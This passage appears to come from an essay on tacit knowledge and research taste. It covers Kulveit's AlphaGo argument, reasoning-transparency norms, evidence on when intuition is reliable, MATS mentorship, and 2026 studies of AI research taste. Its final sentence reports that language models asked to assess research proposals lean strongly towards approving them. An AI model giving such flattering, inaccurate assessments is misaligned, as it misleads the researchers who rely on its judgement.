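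People surely can decide differently from how they talk, but Winfrey is weak evidence of this because Muehlhauser picked her for her success. The argument about the investment fund that Burja's readers discussed has the same flaw. Muehlhauser also cited an answer by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She held that people can do well without LessWrong's methods wherever feedback is quick and easy to get, but that many of their goals lie in areas without such feedback. Nobody finds out in time whether a forty-year investment was safe, or whether it was worth paying to have one's body frozen in the hope of revival. She thought people need explicit methods for such questions.

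Salamon's point is a reason to distrust instinct on such questions, since people have had nothing to train it on, but it does not show that explicit methods answer them well. Muehlhauser concluded that the two kinds of rationality work best together, because explicit reasoning can show people where they need to create faster feedback for themselves.

### Kulveit and AlphaGo

Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) develops the argument in most detail. Legibility here means how well an outsider can follow and check the reasons for a judgement. Kulveit, an alignment researcher, starts from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had two main parts. A tree search looked ahead through possible moves, and its results are easy to follow because they are sequences of board positions. A neural network estimated how promising each position was, drawing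 on a huge number of earlier games, and nobody could trace an estimate back to particular games. Kulveit considers the estimates the more important part, but a spectator who demanded reasons could be given only the sequences.

Kulveit says that people reason in both ways, and that mastering a field often means having something like a well-trained network. He also thinks the mind uses one process to reach conclusions and another to justify them. A person may reach a view by intuition and then find a respectable argument for it. Refuting that argument hardly changes the person's mind, because the view never rested on it. Engineers could similarly justify one of AlphaGo's moves by picking out a few lines of play that agreed with the network's estimate. These might convince a spectator, but he would learn almost nothing about why the program chose the move.

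Kulveit sees three risks in a strong norm of legibility. People come under more pressure to invent arguments for what they already believe. They also get worse at their work, as a Go grandmaster would if he played only the moves he could best justify. And they may abandon a sound intuition because someone has refuted the weak argument they made up for it.

In Kulveit's example, someone asks a colleague why she doubts that a certain productivity system would help a man they know. She doesn't know why, but when pressed she mentions some research she saw on Twitter. The questioner points out that the studies are weak, and she gives way. Kulveit thinks she should have said that she couldn't explain her doubt, that it probably came from meeting about a hundred people on various courses, and that similar feelings had proved right more than half the time.

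AlphaGo is a good comparison, but it supports explicit search more than Kulveit suggests. In 2017 DeepMind tested a successor, AlphaGo Zero, with and without its search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program scored 5,185. At that gap, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. People also have reason to trust AlphaGo's network because the program won, and Kulveit accepts that there is no such test for disagreements of taste among alignment researchers.

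In a later comment on his essay, Kulveit suggested that perhaps the most common cause of effective altruism's problems is the attempt to replace intuitive capacities such as caring with explicit moral reasoning. He thought such reasoning was open to "memetic pressure", meaning that arguments can spread because they are catchy. He gave no cases. Critics might cite Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023, though it is unclear whether moral calculation led him to it, and the rule against taking customers' money is itself explicit. Intuitive caring also has a well-known fault that effective altruists set out to correct, which is that people tend to feel more for someone in front of them than for a stranger abroad in greater need.

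### What the norms ask for

Kulveit was replying to Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) praised legible writing, which readers can easily check and dispute, whether or not it is right. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but Dweck described her experiments so fully that critics can say exactly where they disagree. Early in the Covid pandemic, health authorities said, without giving a source, that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. Someone spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the figure, probably to studies of tuberculosis. Van Nostrand allows that legibility takes time, makes prose dull, helps liars work out what to say, and can kill half-formed ideas. She also accepts a "gut feeling" as a valid ground for a belief, provided the writer labels it as one.

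Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, had a similar norm called reasoning transparency. Muehlhauser, who had moved there, explained it in a 2017 guide. He advised analysts to say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support can be careful study of the research, but it can also be a vague impression or a general intuition about how the world works. When a writer cannot give much of the reasoning, Muehlhauser thinks it is most transparent to say so. In his own report on consciousness, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious and easier to imagine that a crab with about 100,000 is, and he made clear that these were only intuitions.

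So the second premise is false of both norms as written. Someone who follows them can give weight to a judgement she cannot explain, and Kulveit's recommended answer about the productivity system would satisfy both Van Nostrand and Muehlhauser. Kulveit partly expects this, since he says that readers who always understood the norms this way are probably safe. He still worries about how people behave under the norms. In a meeting, an intuition labelled as an intuition may well count for less than a citation, but he offers no evidence of how often this does harm.

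Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives evidence of such pressure from other settings. He argues that when experts have to justify themselves to the public, only other experts could assess many of their real reasons. The pressure to offer reasons the public can follow then distorts what they say and do. They may invent a justification for the paperwork. If they are watched more closely, they may avoid any action they cannot justify publicly. At worst, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. When members of Congress complained that plays funded by the National Endowment for the Arts did badly at the box office, replying that a play was groundbreaking was little use, because outsiders could not tell that judgement from favouritism. The rating service Charity Navigator long scored charities mainly on low overheads, which pushed them to cut staff until they worked less well.

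Nguyen still thinks societies need transparency, because unchecked experts may be biased or corrupt, and he expects no painless solution. The pressure is worst when busy outsiders judge experts by a crude number, which is fairly different from researchers questioning one another on a forum. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of effective altruism, has long criticised the use of overheads to rate charities. But it also publishes estimates for donors who may read little else, so effective altruists can face this problem too.

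### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

How much people lose by discarding judgements they can't explain depends on how good those judgements were. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree on two conditions for skilled intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions worked. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise requires a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

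Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues they used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then taught the cues to new nurses. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

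Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to check. The hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people often feel sure because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy. This complicates Kulveit's worry about people who drop an intuition after losing an argument, because the intuition may come from skill or from prejudice, and they cannot tell which by introspection.

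Research comparing experts with simple formulas gives a further reason for caution. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and in the other 65 there was no difference. Kahneman and Klein take this to show that people do worse than formulas when the cues are weak, largely because people are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently the second time they see it.

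An experiment by Lewis Goldberg in 1970 bears most directly on tacit knowledge. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians knew something about how to weigh the test scores, and an explicit rule derived from their judgements applied that knowledge more consistently than they did. But the method needs a list of the right variables, a measurable outcome and many similar cases, and few decisions about where to give money meet all three conditions.

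### Which of effective altruists' questions qualify?

Some effective altruist work gives people at least some of the feedback they need to develop reliable intuitions. The manager of a bed-net programme can find out within months whether the nets reached people's homes, and researchers can run trials to see whether nets prevent deaths. A grantmaker who backs many small projects will see dozens of outcomes in a few years, though she rarely learns how the projects she rejected would have gone. Nobody has had repeated practice, with feedback, at preventing human extinction or improving life a thousand years from now. Skill at one task also does not automatically carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts, who may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a grantmaker's fine record on small projects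 does not by itself justify trusting her hunches about the far future.

Explicit estimates also go unchecked where feedback is missing. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with effective altruists, many of whom doubted their own figures. One said that expected values in long-term questions were "kind of like magic numbers". Another asked how far a smart non-expert could get by reading. Taillandier and colleagues also describe how Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, revised its estimate for deworming pills in 2012 because the figures behind it contained significant errors. Critics can correct a calculation when it is written down. If the estimate is about the far future, they can still catch bad arithmetic and inconsistent assumptions, which is some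 advantage over a hunch, but they cannot test the most important inputs.

In practice, effective altruists rely on unexplained judgement more than the argument assumes. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that Open Philanthropy's grant decisions "rely crucially on our uncertain, subjective judgments". Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that the funder also stopped publishing detailed accounts of most grants by default.

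The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a mixture of this kind. He complains that critics of effective altruism assume anyone who calculates must obey the result. He thinks people should use numbers to inform their judgement and overrule a calculation when they have good reason to distrust it. Someone who sees a proof that 1 = 0 can be sure it contains a mistake before finding it. A rough calculation in favour of theft deserves similar, if milder, suspicion. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh's experiments reasoned in much the same way.

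One of Chappell's readers objected that people drop the caveats when they repeat numbers. For example, they repeat the estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $5,500, but don't give a range. Chappell replied that the best estimate is what a casual donor needs. That seems right when one charity looks ten times as good as another, but not when it looks only a fifth better. His position also leaves open how much an intuition should count against a calculation in a given case.

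### Using a misgiving without an explanation

A track record can sometimes settle that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder backs 100 projects and 30 of them fail. An adviser looks at each one beforehand and sometimes has misgivings she cannot explain. She has them about 60% of the projects that go on to fail, which is 18 projects, and about 20% of those that go on to succeed, which is 14. Of the 32 projects that worried her, 18 failed. So for a new project of the same kind, a misgiving raises the chance of failure from 30% to about 56%:

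(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

If she has no misgiving, the chance falls to 12 in 68, or about 18%. The funder has used the adviser's tacit knowledge in an explicit calculation without finding out what it consists of. This calculation goes further than Kulveit's recommended answer, in which the speaker's feelings had been right "in more than half of the cases". That figure is of little use without the overall rate of failure. If 56% of all projects failed, an adviser whose misgivings came true 56% of the time would be no help.

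The calculation works only if the adviser writes down her misgivings before anyone knows the results, and if the funder backs enough of the projects she doubts to see how they turn out. The 30% must not already reflect what she has noticed, or the funder will count the same evidence twice. The record also has to be long, because if only ten projects have been tried and three failed, it could easily be luck that she worried about two of the three.

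Even a long record would not show the funder what to fix. If the adviser could say that the project's director had fallen out with his last two accountants, the funder might insist on an outside audit and save the project. And for a project meant to help people a century from now, no record exists to provide the 60% and the 20%, so both figures would be guesses.

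## Is skill in alignment research tacit, and do mentorship programmes such as MATS pass it on?

Alignment researchers constantly make choices that no written procedure covers. They use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, methods and next steps before results are in. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, thinks taste is real and valuable but neither mystical nor innate. He uses the term for the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding which odd result to spend another week on.

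Suppose a newcomer has built a lie detector for a language model, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and labels its statements true or false. It is right 95% of the time on her test set, but hardly better than guessing on questions about dates. She has three weeks left. She could try the detector on a larger model, which would make a more impressive paper, or find out why it fails on dates. Or she could check whether the false statements in her test set happen to be longer than the true ones, in which case the detector may only be measuring length.

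An experienced researcher would probably tell her to check the lengths first, because the check takes an afternoon and a bad result would make the other two options pointless. He could easily state that rule, but would find it much harder to explain how he knew to suspect length out of dozens of possible flaws. He probably learned to do so by being misled himself.

### Why taste is slow to learn

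Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples with known answers. An experiment may give a result within hours or days, so people learn to design experiments fairly quickly. But they may wait months or years to find out whether a project was worth starting. Someone who starts two projects a year will have only twenty examples after a decade, and some of those will mislead her, since a good idea can fail through poor execution. Nanda also warns that people usually become confident in their taste well before it is any good.

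Nanda thinks a mentor speeds this up more than anything else, because a mentor can judge in minutes an idea that would take months to test. He advises newcomers to predict the mentor's answer before asking for it. When they get it wrong, he suggests they repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. They can also write down what they expect from each experiment, review their failures, and guess a paper's results before reading them, though published papers overrepresent successes. Nanda has mentored for MATS, so he is not a neutral judge of mentoring, but his account is consistent with what Kahneman and Klein say about practice and feedback.

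### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet a research manager weekly, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who do.

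Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then mentors' streams within them. The streams and the applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. In summer 2025 MATS admitted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, compared with 33% in summer 2022. It has since moved to three programmes a year, and MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

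How much taste a fellow gets to exercise depends on the stream. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes one stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, in which the mentors set the direction and fellows have "significant tactical freedom". In another, run by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. One biosecurity mentor leaves the choice of project largely to the fellow. Many fellows therefore get much more practice at designing experiments than at choosing problems, which Nanda considers the slowest part of taste to learn.

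### The case for mentoring

Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, gave the core of its case in an online comment when he wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, "including illegible knowledge transfer", with a scarce group of mentors. He presumably means that newcomers learn things their mentors could not spell out for an outsider to check. The full argument is that good alignment research depends on taste, which newcomers cannot get from reading alone and acquire much faster when someone who has it corrects them. Few people can give such correction, so, the argument goes, a programme that finds the most promising newcomers and brings them to those few will produce good researchers sooner than if the newcomers had to manage by themselves.

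The first and third steps have some support from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations that MATS selected from across the field, and he describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to cultivate. Organisations were short of senior people who could supervise, and each supervisor could take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. The organisations therefore preferred to hire people who needed little supervision.

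Teichman also found that employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship provides such an endorsement, so its alumni might do well in the job market even if they had learned nothing. Organisations told him that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, which suggests that taste is hard to detect even for organisations that value it.

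MATS has tested the second step, that mentoring passes on research taste, mostly by asking its own fellows. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 38% of them said mentorship was its most valuable element. Fellows put the improvement in their research taste at 1.35 points out of 10 on average, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. This order fits Nanda's view that taste develops slowly. But people are poor judges of a skill they are only beginning to acquire, and most would expect to have improved after months of hard work.

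In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. Some 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. One wrote that the greatest benefit was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another cited a better picture of the field, absorbed by "osmosis" from seminars, peers and parties, which sounds more like acquiring Collins's collective tacit knowledge than like an apprenticeship. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week over twelve weeks gets only twelve hours with them, whereas Chin advises working under a master for years.

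More recently, MATS reported that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. This may be because of what they learned in the programme, but MATS admits very few applicants, and many of those it admits might have succeeded anyway. The programme also gives fellows a respected name on their CV, a reference from a known researcher, and contacts. In the 2024 survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through it.

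### A comparison that would help

Selection can inflate such figures a good deal. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, Arb Research tracked 101 people who had attended the camp, a similar but less selective programme. Of these, 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards. When Arb excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, only 8 remained who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

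MATS could learn more by comparing the last applicants it admitted with the first ones it rejected. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference between them a few years later would probably be due to the programme. A lottery among applicants close to the line would be better. Either way, counting jobs would not be enough, because references and contacts also lead to jobs. To isolate taste, evaluators could give both groups the same unfinished projects, ask what each person would do next and why, and have experienced researchers grade the answers without knowing who had been a fellow. They could also ask both groups to predict the results of unpublished experiments, since those predictions could be scored without relying on the graders' taste. To measure the mentor's contribution, MATS would have to vary the amount of mentoring while keeping the stipend, office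 and peers the same.

A single cohort would be barely large enough to detect a large effect. Suppose a lottery admits 100 people and turns away 100, and that 65% of the first group and 50% of the second later do well. The standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it typically varies by chance) is about 7 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be distinguishable from chance but a 5-point gap would not.

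No such comparison exists in public. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants. A lottery would be awkward for MATS because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, but following up past applicants would not interfere with those choices. Kidd favours independent evaluation in principle, but thinks the evaluators would need serious expertise in AI safety strategy because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term and the available proxies may badly mislead. That is a fair point about measuring the programme's ultimate value, but evaluators could test whether fellows predict experimental results better without having to measure that value.

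### Mentors and protégés in other sciences

The best outside evidence comes from *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), which used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Famous mentors attract the best students and can help their careers, so the study compared mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time, some of whom later won a scientific prize, and looked at students trained before the prize. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as matched students to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

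Ma and colleagues conclude that the future prizewinners had a hidden ability that their students learned. They also found that students did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. This would be expected if mentors pass on a general sense of how to do important work, which students can apply to other topics.

However, matching cannot rule out other explanations. Ambitious students may have heard which mentors were doing the most exciting work long before it showed in the mentors' publication records. And a mentor who has since won a prize is well placed to nominate a former student for one. The students also typically spent years with their mentors, in fields with established standards of good work. The study makes it more plausible that taste can pass from mentor to student, but it provides little evidence about what twelve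 weeks of mentorship can achieve in a young field.

### What if the mentor is wrong?

Alignment researchers disagree about what good work looks like. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued for years about how hard alignment is and which approaches could work. Kulveit traces their disagreement partly to taste. Where their judgements conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and a pupil who absorbed that person's taste would absorb the mistake too. Neither has had much chance to test his judgement, because the methods they disagree about are meant for AI systems more capable than any that existed when they formed their views. Kahneman and Klein would not expect reliable intuition to develop in such an environment.

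Nanda's exercise of predicting the mentor's answer makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives the learner fast feedback only on whether she agrees with her mentor. She could become excellent at predicting his answers without getting any better at research. Nanda also tells learners to ask for reasons and to be critical, which helps when the mentor can give his real reasons, but he often can't if the knowledge is tacit.

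The objection is much weaker for smaller decisions. If a mentor predicts that the lie detector is only measuring length, the fellow will know by the evening whether the mentor was right, and a mentor who has supervised dozens of projects has had many such predictions tested. Fellows have good reason to defer to that kind of judgement, but less reason to defer on whether lie detectors will matter in ten years. MATS also tries to choose mentors with varied research agendas because it expects some to be dead ends. That protects the field from one person's mistakes, but a fellow still works mainly with one mentor or team.

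### How much of taste can be written down?

Nanda has published long guides to the research process, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a set of exercises for developing taste. Both would have little point if taste were wholly inexpressible. Nanda divides taste into several ingredients, only one of which is gut feeling. Another is a conceptual framework, meaning knowledge of how the models work, what earlier researchers found, and what each technique can and can't reveal. People can learn most of this from papers and courses, and it helps them explain or overrule their gut feelings. This part of taste belongs to what Skycak calls the trunk of a subject.

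The rest fits Polanyi's middle claim, that stating the knowledge would not give a learner the skill. In one of Olah's exercises, a researcher lists some ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they disagree about. The instructions are fully explicit, but the exercise works only if someone with taste supplies the ratings. Guides like these tell newcomers how to learn more from a mentor, and perhaps how to rely on one less, but nobody has tested how far a diligent reader could get without one.

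### Can AI systems acquire taste?

AI systems now do a good deal of research work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, and that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

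Such tasks mostly test execution. The researcher who hands one over has already decided that it is worth doing and roughly what a good result would look like. The agent still makes small decisions, but it doesn't decide how much time the project deserves. Researchers may also have become better at picking tasks that agents can manage, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

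Two other 2026 studies test judgement more directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models 8 open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study measured taste by how much computation a researcher needs, running experiments one after another, to match a human expert's result. A researcher who needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's taste. On this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At the new rate it would improve sixteenfold in a year, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

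Models do worse at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Because this measures agreement with human researchers, a model that proposed something better than what they did would score lower. TasteVal avoids this by testing whether an experiment gets the result, but that requires setting the research problem in advance.

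The same difference affects how models could be trained. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to pick the better of two research ideas, using 11,488 pairs labelled with the idea that scored higher on a public benchmark. Such training can capture a judgement that nobody has put into words, as it did with pictures of cats. But it needs thousands of cases in which the better idea is known, and no such collection exists for the big strategic questions in alignment. Developers could instead train models on the opinions of senior researchers, but the models would then inherit the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

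Teichman's interviewees expected that within two to five years organisations would want fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with taste and strategic judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's results give some reason to doubt that such people will keep their advantage in experimental design, where models began to improve faster at about the time Teichman finished his interviews. The expectation still looks reasonable for choosing problems.

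It also makes apprenticeship harder, because many researchers have acquired their taste through junior technical work. Interviewees told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it uncritically. But a newcomer whose agents can run ten experiments in the time one used to take will find out much sooner which of her hunches were wrong. She would be unwise to rely on a model to replace her mentor's judgement too, because according to *rTaste* (2026), Ho and colleagues found that when language models are asked whether research proposals are sound, they lean strongly towards approving them.
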